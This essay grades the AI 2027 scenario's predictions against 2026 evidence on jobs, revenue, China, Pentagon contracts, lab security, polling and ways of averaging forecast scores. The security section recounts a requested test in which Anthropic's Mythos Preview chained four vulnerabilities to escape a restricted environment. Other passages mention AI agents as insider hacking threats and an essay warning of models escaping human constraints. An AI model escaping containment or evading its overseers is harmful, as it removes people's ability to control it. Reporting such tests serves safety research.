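Most of the differences come from who answers and how the survey counts them. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so a survey that counts a firm with 10,000 staff the same as a firm with five will give a low figure. Ramp's clients include unusually many technology companies. The Census figure is probably the best guide to how many firms use AI at all, but a poor guide to how many workers do.

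All the surveys show adoption growing fast, but they also show that most firms use AI for only one or two functions, or only occasionally. Todd reports that AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. So adoption, like revenue, grew faster than people expected, but from a low level.

### Jobs

In its late 2026 chapter, "AI Takes Some Jobs", AI 2027 predicts turmoil for junior software engineers. It also predicts that AI will create some new jobs and that people who can manage teams of AIs will do very well.

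AI has had little visible effect on total employment. Since 2022, according to SIEPR, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. Only 5% of firms in the Census data report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. In October, Todd still saw no large effects on employment or GDP.

Young workers have fared worse. The unemployment rate for recent US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in payroll records that employment of young software developers and customer service staff had fallen since late 2022, while employment of older people in the same jobs had held steady or grown. In June 2026, Lichtenberg credited Brynjolfsson in *‘It’s not going away’* with calling the crisis in entry-level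 jobs early.

The timing weakens the case for blaming AI. Models could do very little of a junior developer's work in 2022, and US interest rates had begun to rise several months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. After Brynjolfsson and his colleagues added controls for such effects, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, when models were better and more firms were using them. AI is a more plausible cause of this smaller, later decline.

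Figures from July 2026 fit the same pattern. In payroll data that Platformer cites, early-career jobs fell by 2.7% during the year, while jobs for people aged 35–40 grew by 1.6%. US job postings for software developers have risen by 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and senior roles make up 71% of the increase. Junior developers are doing worse than senior ones, as AI 2027 predicted, but the other 29% of the increase was in less senior roles, so demand for less experienced developers hasn't collapsed. The prediction deserves about half credit because it got the direction right, but "turmoil" is too strong a word for a fall of a few percent.

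Layoffs that companies blame on AI are weak evidence either way. SIEPR notes that some of these companies seem to be freeing up cash to invest in AI, or reversing pandemic hiring. Morningstar reports that an April study by an OpenAI economist found that jobs exposed to AI were more likely to be reorganized or to expand than to disappear, though OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion.

AI 2027 doesn't predict large effects on employment in 2026, so small ones don't count against it. In the scenario's October 2027, AIs do 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but a footnote by the AI Futures Project has unemployment only 1% higher than a year before and economists still arguing about the cause. Employment figures for 2026 are therefore weak evidence about whether the 2027 chapters will come true. Economists' opinions have shifted more than the data. In July more than 200 economists,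 AI researchers and others signed a statement that AI might transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did. The signers included Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Nobel laureates who had been prominent sceptics.

### Record revenue and a quiet economy

AI companies can grow their revenue several-fold in a year while national statistics hardly change, partly because that revenue is still small relative to the economy. $100 billion a year is a huge sum for two young companies, but even if every customer were American, it would be only about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion the US economy produces each year.

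AI also helps with only a small share of work. Suppose AI cuts the time for each assisted task by 30%, within the 10% to 56% range that SIEPR reports for trials of software tools and customer support. If AI helps with 5.7% of tasks, it saves 5.7% × 30%, or about 1.7% of working time. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.6% a year, which ordinary economic fluctuations can easily hide. Some of the time saved won't turn into extra output, either.

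SIEPR adds two other reasons for delay. AI may speed up one step of a process while a step it can't help with still limits the overall speed. Firms may also become less productive at first, because they have to spend time reorganizing before they benefit from a new technology. American companies bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the gains didn't show up in productivity statistics until the late 1990s.

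Steve Newman argued on Second Thoughts that businesses find it hard to fit AI into their work, which he took as a reason to doubt that good benchmark scores would quickly lead to large effects. Lifland replied that such anecdotes should count for little beside the "insane revenue trend", which suggests that many businesses are integrating AI quickly. He also called the claim that integration is sometimes difficult very weak. Kokotajlo similarly said that revenue is closely tied to what AI can do in the real world.

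Newman agreed that revenue was extremely high for such a young technology. But he thought it was very low compared with what the models ought to be worth if their benchmark scores meant what they seem to mean. He attributed the gap to difficulties with integration and to the models' skills being more uneven than the benchmarks suggest.

Newman's argument depends on how much revenue a given level of ability should bring in. In AI 2027, the leading company earns $55 billion a year by the end of 2026 from models with an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. Anthropic was already earning more than that in September, with models whose 80% horizon was probably a few hours. Customers are therefore paying more than in the scenario, for less capable models. If integration were holding sales back more than the AI Futures Project had assumed, we would expect the opposite.

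But high revenue doesn't show that AI has spread widely. A small number of heavy users, most likely programmers, could account for much of it. Claude Code alone was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025, months after its launch. The AI Futures Project also warns that revenue depends on things other than ability, such as how much computing power a company sets aside for customers and its profit margin. Lifland is probably right that revenue is better evidence of AI's usefulness than anecdotes are, but Newman's doubts still apply outside software, where most firms are running pilots and few have reorganized their work.

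## Governments, China, security and public opinion

Few of AI 2027's political predictions include numbers, so a grader has to decide whether each event happened, whether it took the form the scenario describes, and how much an outsider could know about it. Dealings between AI companies and the US government developed faster than the scenario predicted and went less smoothly. China's government did far less than predicted, at least in public.

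### China's national project

In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies, gives in to hawks who fear losing the race to AGI. The state first sets up a channel for AI companies to share what they know. Over the next year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The collective gets a huge new datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and the use of almost half of China's AI computing power.

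As far as the AI Futures Project could tell, none of this had happened by August 2026, and it called the chapter "more of a miss". The team admits it has no special expertise on China, but argues it would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and made getting chips a high priority.

That argument is stronger for some parts of the prediction than for others. A record-breaking datacentre at a nuclear plant is hard to hide. If one site took more than 80% of new chips, China's other big technology companies would run short, and their customers and investors would notice. But in the scenario, companies start by sharing ideas, and a government could arrange that in secret. So a grader can be fairly confident that China hadn't centralised its computing power by August, but much less confident that it hadn't arranged for companies to share ideas.

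FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), published in April, also notes China's absence and takes the quiet year as a reason to expect a smaller role for China in what follows. That was premature, because China also holds back until mid-2026 in the scenario. China's absence only began to count against AI 2027 in the summer.

Two developments in November suggest that Chinese officials are paying more attention to advanced AI. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which contains warnings that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative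 outlet. In the same month, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) on the news site ifeng.

The essay and the legislative plans show a kind of awakening, but they are about keeping AI under control. In AI 2027's mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese leadership wakes up to the danger of coming second and responds by pooling chips and planning a theft. The story's closest match to the concern about control comes about a year later, when Chinese diplomats sound out the United States on an arms control treaty in August 2027 and China joins calls for a pause in October. A government can worry about losing control and race at the same time, and one essay doesn't set policy, so neither development is enough to make the mid-2026 chapter's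 prediction correct.

### The model gap and China's share of chips

The same chapter's estimate of China's lag held up better. In the scenario, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models. AI Futures Project puts the real gap at about seven months, using the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. The index compares models that outsiders can test, while the scenario compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, some of which OpenBrain uses in-house first. AI 2027 discusses this problem in a footnote. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but AI 2027 considers the true gap longer because OpenAI had probably had something similar for months. The same adjustment applies in 2026, when Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and announced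 it on 7 April. That adds six weeks to any gap measured from the announcement. The real gap in mid-2026 was therefore probably somewhat more than seven months, which is still close to the prediction.

AI 2027 also puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 12%. The project says it doesn't have a great sense of the true figure but still finds 12% reasonable. This only weakly confirms the estimate, since it mostly means that nothing has contradicted it. The project has stopped grading its prediction for the largest Chinese company's computing budget because it has too little data.

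AI 2027's footnotes would allow a tougher test. They put China at 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, which at 12% implies about 25 million worldwide, and they split the 1.5 million added in the previous year by source:

| Source of new chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's own chips | 800,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 450,000 |
| Legal imports | 250,000 |

China would still have the scenario's 12% share if smugglers had brought in only half as many chips and Huawei had made 28% more. But it would depend much less on evading US export controls, so a crackdown on smuggling would hurt it less than the scenario implies.

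### Washington and the AI companies

AI 2027 predicts that in late 2026 the Defense Department will quietly begin contracting directly with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, and that bureaucracy will slow the work down. The Pentagon actually signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, more than a year earlier than predicted.

The relationship then broke down in a way the early chapters don't depict. FutureSearch's account begins in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to cross certain lines in its work for the military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also threatened to make Anthropic remove safety guardrails under the Defense Production Act, which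 lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and by April federal judge Rita Lin had blocked it, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Meanwhile, OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused and expanded its Pentagon contract.

Whether this is a hit depends on which company stands for OpenBrain. OpenAI's dealings with the Pentagon look much like the scenario's, but those of Anthropic, which had become the leading company by revenue by September 2026, look nothing like them. The word "quietly" also fits badly, since the dispute was public from the start. These events are among the easiest political facts to establish because contracts, presidential orders and court rulings leave records, so almost all the uncertainty is about how to match them to the text.

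In AI 2027, officials draw up a plan in August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take datacentres from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. The Pentagon actually threatened to use the act about a year and a half earlier, against a leading company, over what its model would and wouldn't do. A grader would mark the prediction as early if it were scored as "the government considers using the act against AI companies", but wrong if the purpose had to match.

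In October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In AI 2027 the idea of superintelligence reaches the President's circle in May 2027 and still sounds like science fiction to most officials, so the name alone is ahead of the scenario's timeline. The administration's policy is harder to compare with that timeline. Three weeks before the announcement, the President had dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

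Between February and October 2027, the US government in AI 2027 goes from trusting OpenBrain to sharing control of it. The real US government has already used threats, a blacklist and a task force, but it has no seat in any AI company's management. It has been more hostile than the scenario's government is in 2026 and less involved than the scenario's government is in late 2027, so its behavior doesn't match any single date in the scenario.

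### Security levels and stolen weights

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain at SL2 in early 2026, a level it describes as typical of a fast-growing technology company with about 3,000 staff, and at SL3 by mid-2026. At SL3 a company can protect itself from criminal hacking groups and its own disgruntled employees, but not from the spies of a major state.

In its August regrade, AI Futures Project doubted that any leading company had reached the higher security level, because it judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against today's AI agents. These agents can hack, and RAND's scale doesn't clearly cover them as attackers. The project added that security might look better if one considered only the protection of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model.

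The prediction is undecided on the narrower reading. *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the security levels for protecting weights, so the project's stricter reading goes beyond the scale. But SL3 covers insiders, and an AI agent that works inside the company with access to its systems is a kind of insider. FutureSearch recounts a test in which Anthropic's researchers put Mythos Preview in a restricted environment and told it to break out. The model combined four vulnerabilities, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. This wasn't a breach, because the researchers had asked for the escape, but a company whose model can do this needs defences against its own models as well as human intruders.

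In November, Anthropic decided to postpone a training run, partly to improve its security. This is further evidence that the company didn't consider its protection good enough, months after OpenBrain would have reached SL3, but it doesn't show Anthropic's level on the scale. "Probably not reached" seems the best grade, with moderate confidence because outsiders usually learn about a company's security only when it fails.

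In AI 2027, Chinese spies plan a theft of model weights in mid-2026 and carry it out in February 2027, a major event in the plot. Neither FutureSearch's April review nor the project's August regrade mentions a theft from a leading US company. If none took place in 2026, that matches the scenario.

AI 2027's prediction that spies are already at work in 2026 may well be true, but public evidence is unlikely to settle it soon. In the scenario, a monitoring program detects the stolen files leaving and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House, but there is no public announcement. A real company would have similar reasons to stay silent. Chinese agents in the scenario also constantly take algorithmic secrets, which someone can pass on in conversation without creating unusual network traffic.

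### Withholding the strongest models

In the scenario, OpenBrain sells its best models to the public throughout 2026. It first holds one back in January 2027, when it keeps Agent-2 for its own research, citing the model's dangers.

In early 2026, the real companies looked more open than the ones in AI 2027. A reader of the AI Futures Project's February grading pointed out that customers seemed to get the best coding models about a month after the companies did. AI 2027 had led him to expect a gap of at least four months, during which a company would make a great deal of progress internally. He admitted that he was partly guessing.

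Two months later Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. FutureSearch reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected competitors to develop similar abilities within six to eighteen months.

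This was about nine months ahead of the scenario, but it was a different kind of restriction. In the scenario, only a small circle knows what Agent-2 can do, whereas Anthropic published an evaluation of Mythos Preview and described its most alarming results. The restriction also lasted only nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic opened a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. In the scenario, nobody outside OpenBrain and the government gets Agent-2 in the following months, except the Chinese spies who steal it.

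By November the companies had become more cautious again. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house for good. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The report relies on what employees told journalists, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap itself fits AI 2027's description of the public falling further behind what the companies have.

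### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could work on security and alignment. He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

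AI 2027's early chapters include no slowdown like Anthropic's. OpenBrain puts Agent-1 to work on AI research while still improving the model. The first serious argument about stopping comes in September 2027, when the safety team wants to take Agent-4 out of use. The leadership hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind. Anthropic slowed down in a closer race, and without the evidence of sabotage that the scenario's researchers have.

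The delay is also small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Delaying one training run by six weeks probably has so little effect because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors haven't stopped. The 14-day wait could matter more in the long run, since it applies to every new model and directly slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. How much it matters depends on whether Anthropic keeps to it once waiting starts to hurt the company.

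The pause also complicates any later verdict on the scenario. In August, the AI Futures Project clarified that its current forecasts apply only if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. A long voluntary slowdown therefore wouldn't make those forecasts wrong, but it would make AI 2027 wrong, because the scenario also describes how companies and governments react.

### What Americans worry about

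In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4. The August regrade found the project's largest error on this measure, for which the survey showed no movement.

The survey is almost certainly the monthly poll behind Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The poll's question closely matches the scenario's wording, and its category "advancement of computers/technology" matches a question in the 2025 forecasting survey. The median respondent to the forecasting survey expected 2% of Americans to give this answer by the end of 2025, up from a little over 0.4% in 2024. Epoch AI put the actual figure at 0.625%.

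The 2026 figures are not clearly higher. Gallup recorded under 0.5% in six of the nine months from January to September, and 1% in April, August and September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

A poll like this can hardly detect change at such low levels. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so 1% of the sample is 12 people. Its stated margin of error of 4 percentage points applies to answers near 50%. For an answer that 1% of people give, the margin is about 0.8 points. If the true share stayed at 1%, chance alone could produce results from 0.2% to 1.8%, which Gallup would report as "less than 0.5%", 1% or 2%.

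Turning these readings into a pace gives almost any low number. Suppose concern grew from 0.45% at the scenario's publication to 20% in October 2027, by the same factor each month. It would have reached 3.9% by September 2026, so a reading of 1% gives:

pace = ln(1 / 0.45) / ln(3.9 / 0.45) ≈ 0.37

Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the pace anything from 0.05 to 0.56. The straight-line formula gives 0.05 even for exactly 1%. Steady growth may also be the wrong assumption, because the scenario's 20% follows a newspaper scandal, and scandals produce jumps. But the project evidently expected some rise before the scandal, because it counts the flat line as an error.

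The project has good reasons to doubt its choice of survey. Gallup asks an open question and sorts the answers into categories, so someone who fears losing a job to AI may be counted under "unemployment". People can also become much more worried about AI while still thinking the government is a bigger problem. A poll by the online magazine The Argument asked voters for their top two issues, and 6% included AI. A quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct and still didn't rank AI as an important issue. Letting voters name two issues probably raises the figure, so the 6% doesn't show that concern has grown.

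Other polls measure whether people like AI, rather than how much they think about it. Gallup (2026), a survey conducted with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. This fits the direction of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain is deeply unpopular by July 2027.

The project's impression that AI is far more salient than a year ago is weak evidence, because people who forecast AI for a living spend most of their time around others who talk about it. Gallup at least polls people who don't. Its question would also work well for testing the scenario's own prediction, since if 20% of Americans named AI, the result would be too large to attribute to sampling error. The error in the early chapters therefore looks real, but its size is almost impossible to measure. A better test for 2026 would ask people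 directly how worried they are about AI, using the same wording every month.

### The protest in Washington

AI 2027's late 2026 chapter includes a 10,000-person protest in Washington against AI. Neither of the project's gradings covers it, because the first dealt with 2025 and the second stopped at mid-2026. The chapter runs to the end of the year, so January 2027 is the fair time to score it.

This should be one of the easier events to check, since a crowd of that size in the capital attracts cameras. But organisers and police often disagree about numbers, and a march about jobs or datacentres may include many people who oppose AI without being a protest against AI. A grader should decide whose count to use and which marches qualify before looking at the result.

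The protesters' motive in AI 2027 is more informative than their number. They fear that the next wave of AI will take their jobs. The employment figures show little sign of this for most workers so far, and in September only 1% of Americans named unemployment as the country's most important problem. A large protest would therefore need another cause, such as datacentres or safety, which would make it weaker evidence that events were following the scenario.

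### Why a single pace misleads here

The shortcut for the pace, time allowed divided by time taken, gives odd results for political events.

| Event | Scenario | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contracts directly with the leading company | Late 2026 | July 2025, with Anthropic | 4.5 to 7 |
| Leading company withholds its best model | January 2027 | April 2026 | 1.75 |
| China starts to centralise AI research | Mid-2026 | Not visible by August 2026 | Below 1 |

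The first figure is absurd, because moving through the scenario at six times its speed from April 2025 would have put the start of takeoff in July 2025. An official can sign a contract whenever the budget allows, so an early signature doesn't mean AI is further along. Benchmark scores and time horizons are different, because a model usually has to pass through lower values before reaching higher ones.

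The wording also makes a large difference. Under the website's later wording, "scaling up", the pace is at least 1.5 instead of at least 4.5, because OpenAI had expanded its contract by April, a year after publication. A single number also can't show the reversal in the Anthropic contract. A grader in August 2025 would have scored the partnership as early, but by March 2026 the government was trying to end it.

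An event that hasn't happened gives only an upper limit on the pace, and that limit falls every month. If China began to centralise its AI research in July 2027, 27 months after publication instead of the 15 that AI 2027 predicted, the pace would be 0.56. If China never does, the pace is zero, but its leaders would then have chosen another policy, and the predicted trajectory would be wrong rather than late.

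Averaging the table would make matters worse. Even with a zero for China, the mean is above 2, so politics would seem to be moving at more than twice the scenario's speed in a period when the scenario's main political event did not happen. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by judging most political claims in words, which seems right. A useful record gives the date, the differences in form and the grader's confidence separately.

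Some political events affect the speed of AI, which is another reason to keep them out of the same average. If other companies copied and extended Anthropic's delay, capabilities would fall behind AI 2027's dates because companies had become cautious earlier than AI 2027 predicted. The capability scores would drop, while the shortcut would give the caution a pace above 1. Averaging the two would partly cancel them out, although both would come from the same decision.

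## Ways of averaging the scores, and how the verdict changes

Even without the political events, there are several ways to average the numerical predictions. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project scored 15 of them, using data up to the end of 2025. It averaged the scores within each category of prediction, then averaged the categories. Depending on whether it used means or medians, reality was moving at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, which the project summarised as roughly 65%. Without the categories, the 15 scores had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

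These figures all describe the same events, but takeoff would start in May 2027 at 84% of the scenario's pace and in April 2028 at 58%.

### Seven predictions about computing power

The project prefers category averages because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power, which gives compute 47% of the weight in a direct average. The team doesn't consider compute central enough to justify that much weight. Most of its uncertainty about timelines is about how capable a given amount of compute will make AI, and it can track capability more directly.

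A rough calculation shows whether compute can explain the gap. If 15 scores have a mean of 0.75, they add up to 11.25. The project judged compute growth to be mostly on pace, so suppose that the seven compute scores average 1. The other eight then average (11.25 − 7) / 8 ≈ 0.53. Now suppose that compute is one of five equally weighted categories and that the other four also average 0.53:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.53 ≈ 0.62

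This result is in the middle of the project's 58–66% range. It would be 0.65 with four categories and 0.61 with six, so assuming five makes little difference. The weight on compute is enough to explain why the two methods disagree. Without compute, the result would be 0.53.

Grouping also makes sense because the seven compute predictions aren't seven separate pieces of evidence. A company that buys more chips also needs more power and has higher computing costs, so if one of these predictions is right, the others probably are too. When n measurements all have the same correlation r with each other, averaging them is only as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

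n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

If the seven compute scores have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, which is only a guess, they count as 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent scores.

Events in 2026 also support the project's reason, because spending on chips was a poor guide to how capable the models were. Datacentre spending grew faster than predicted, while Anthropic trained most of its models with a small fraction of the compute that AI 2027 assumed.

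A drawback of grouping is that a category with one prediction counts as much as a category with seven. Uplift, which scored 0.17, seems to have been alone in its category, and it was the prediction the team was least able to measure. If there were five categories, raising the uplift score from 0.17 to 1 would raise the average across categories by 17 percentage points. It would raise the direct average by only about 6 points, if uplift was one of the 15 predictions.

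A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading on LessWrong asked how much its estimates changed with each new data point. In November, 19 months after the scenario was published, Lifland and colleagues put AI's speed-up of research five months ahead of it. On this measure, reality had covered 24 months of the story in 19, a pace of 1.26. Replacing the February score of 0.17 with 1.26, and leaving the other February scores alone, would raise the five-category average from 0.62 to 0.84, closing more than half of the gap between reality's pace and the scenario's.

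The project chose the method that gave the lower score, so it would be a mistake to suspect it of choosing a method to flatter itself. But the score was lower partly because that method gave a lot of weight to a guess.

Instead of averaging the scores for the benchmark predictions, a grader could use the statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on one numerical scale, so it can compare AI models that never took the same tests. The grader could work out how much capability AI 2027's predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Cybench imply, then see when real models reached it. That would produce one pace for all the benchmarks. It wouldn't help to combine benchmarks with revenue, power or uplift, though, and faulty tests would still distort the result.

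### Where the August increase came from

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, the project raised its estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75% as his single figure. This figure and the earlier 65% combine different measures, so the increase doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up.

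Some of the increase from 65% to 75% was real. In February, revenue scored about 1.16 and valuation 0.44, for an average of 0.80. By spring, the valuation score had risen to between 0.87 and 1, depending on whose prices one trusts. Even if the revenue score had stayed the same, the average of the two would have risen to between 1.02 and 1.08. That adds four to six points to a five-category average, or around half of the increase.

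The rest could come from progress elsewhere or from changes to the inputs, of which the AI Futures Project lists three. It dropped old predictions, in particular the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures. It also left out the prediction for the largest Chinese company's computing budget. And it estimated uplift from public and internal models separately, where before it had compared one estimate with both of the scenario's values.

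Dropping the SWE-bench Verified score of 0.19 alone raises the direct mean from 0.75 to (11.25 − 0.19) / 14 ≈ 0.79. Dropping the seven compute predictions lowers it if they were on pace. In the extreme case where all seven scored exactly 1, removing them along with SWE-bench would leave seven scores with a mean of 0.58. The combined removals could have raised or lowered the mean, so they weren't a trick to get a better grade.

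Splitting uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models can change a score without any new evidence about AI. Suppose that uplift started at 1.10x, and that the scenario predicted 1.30x for public models and 1.50x for internal ones. A grader who uses a single estimate of 1.15x gets paces of 0.25 and 0.125. If the grader then decides that 1.15x is right for public models but that internal ones give 1.25x, the internal pace triples to 0.375. Using separate estimates is arguably better, because AI companies use models that the public doesn't have yet, but it makes the August score hard to compare with the February one.

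The choice of measures can also produce most of the 70–90% range. The project's worst prediction was about public salience, which showed no change in the survey it chose. If five other categories averaged a pace of 0.90 and salience had a pace of zero, the average of all six would be 0.75. A grader would then put progress at either 90% or 75% of the predicted pace, depending on whether they counted one poll question that the project suspects was the wrong one to ask.

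In March, a reader of the AI Futures Project's February post shared an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had made without a formula. It put the pace at 70%, with a range of 60–80%. The model raised the figure from 65% mainly because of higher revenue and rapid gains in computer use, where the best OpenAI score on OSWorld-Verified had gone from 47.3% to 75.0% in one generation. It kept the figure below 80% because SWE-bench Verified had become untrustworthy, and because METR had found that software maintainers would reject roughly half the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. The 70% falls between the project's two estimates, but it also depends on how the model weighted the evidence, which no one can see.

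### What each kind of average assumes

The mean and the median don't account for how the things being scored affect each other, and this can matter more than the choice of categories. If one part of the scenario is moving at a pace of 0.2 and another at 1.0, there are at least four sensible ways to combine them.

The **arithmetic mean** is (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6. It suits inputs where more of one makes up for less of the other. AI 2027 treats overall progress this way, attributing half to better algorithms and half to more compute. If algorithms improved at 0.2 times the predicted rate and compute grew as predicted, overall progress would run at 0.6 times the predicted rate.

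The **geometric mean** is √(0.2 × 1.0) ≈ 0.45. It suits inputs that multiply, where each can partly replace the other but there is no output if either is missing. Economists often model research this way, with researchers' labour and experiments as the inputs. The mean can also use unequal weights. If labour counts for a third and compute for two thirds, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used, a labour pace of 0.2 gives 0.2^(1/3) ≈ 0.58.

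The **harmonic mean** is 2 / (1/0.2 + 1/1.0) ≈ 0.33. It suits steps that follow one another. Suppose the scenario allows six months for each of two steps. The first takes 30 months at a pace of 0.2, and the second takes six at a pace of 1.0, so the pair takes 36 months instead of 12.

The **minimum** is 0.2. It suits a bottleneck, such as two projects that start together and must both finish before anything else can happen. If each should take 12 months, a score of 0.2 means the slower one takes 60, and finishing the other on time doesn't shorten the wait.

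People who build composite indicators, which combine several measures into one index, have long argued over compensability, or how far a high score should make up for a low one. The best-known case is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries on health, education and income. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean, so high incomes could fully make up for bad schools. The United Nations then switched to the geometric mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same arithmetic mean as three scores of 0.7, but their geometric mean is 0.62 instead of 0.70.

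AI 2027 needs a similar decision. Revenue can make up for a shortage of investment, because it pays for chips. It's much less clear that revenue can make up for AI that is bad at research. Whether one score should be able to offset another depends on what causes what in the 2027 chapters.

The choice of average matters more when the scores are further apart. The table applies each average to the example scores of 0.2 and 1.0 above and to two sets of real scores. The February set has the five known scores for areas other than compute: uplift (0.17), SWE-bench Verified (0.19), valuation (0.44), time horizon (1.04) and revenue (about 1.16). The late 2026 set has time horizon (about 0.6), valuation (0.87), revenue (1.25) and uplift (1.26). Its time horizon score is the middle of the range that looks likely for December.

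| Average | 0.2 and 1.0 | Five February scores | Four late 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The verdict depended heavily on the type of average in February, but much less by late 2026, because the lowest scores had risen or dropped out. The last column is generous, though. It leaves out training run size and public salience, which both have low scores, and the uplift figure has a wide margin of error. For example, converting METR's central estimate to a 2.6x multiplier puts uplift only about two months ahead of the scenario instead of five.

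### On pace, but not accurate

The four late 2026 scores average a pace of 1.00, but none of them is 1.00. AI 2027 overestimated time horizons and valuation and underestimated revenue and uplift, and these errors happened to cancel.

The four errors, −0.40, −0.13, +0.25 and +0.26, average to about zero because the positive and negative errors cancel. Without the signs, the mean error is 0.26, so a typical prediction in this set was about a quarter too fast or too slow. For the five February scores, the mean error is −0.40 with signs and 0.48 without, because most of those errors had the same sign and few cancelled.

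The signed error shows whether reality is generally behind or ahead of the scenario, so it is needed for moving the remaining dates earlier or later. The absolute error is a better guide to how far to trust any particular prediction about 2027. A scenario whose scores were all 0.95 or 1.05 would have the same average as AI 2027's late 2026 set but be a much better forecast.

Mixed errors like these are common. On Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra reviewed the predictions for 2025 she had registered in December 2024 and found she had been "somewhat too bullish" about benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue. The usual view is the reverse, that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's practical usefulness. Respondents to the survey she took part in made the same errors overall, overestimating SWE-bench Verified scores and underestimating the AI companies' combined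 revenue by about half. Averaging these errors with their signs would have let them partly cancel, making the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

In his October review of forecasters, Todd cites the project's 70–90% figure and ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. He may be right, but that figure measures pace, so it doesn't support his ranking. Other people's poor forecasts are stronger evidence. Todd had forecast 23% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but models reached 53% a year before that.

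When a quantity is growing fast, a pace close to 1 can also accompany a large error in the quantity itself. Revenue's pace was only 1.25, but the scenario's figure for September 2026 was more than 40% below Anthropic's actual revenue.

Todd grades his own forecasts differently, by checking whether each result fell inside the interval he had given. Three did, and his other two forecasts were much too slow. This method rewards forecasters who know how unsure they are. It won't work for most of AI 2027's predictions, because a story has to be written with one number for each.

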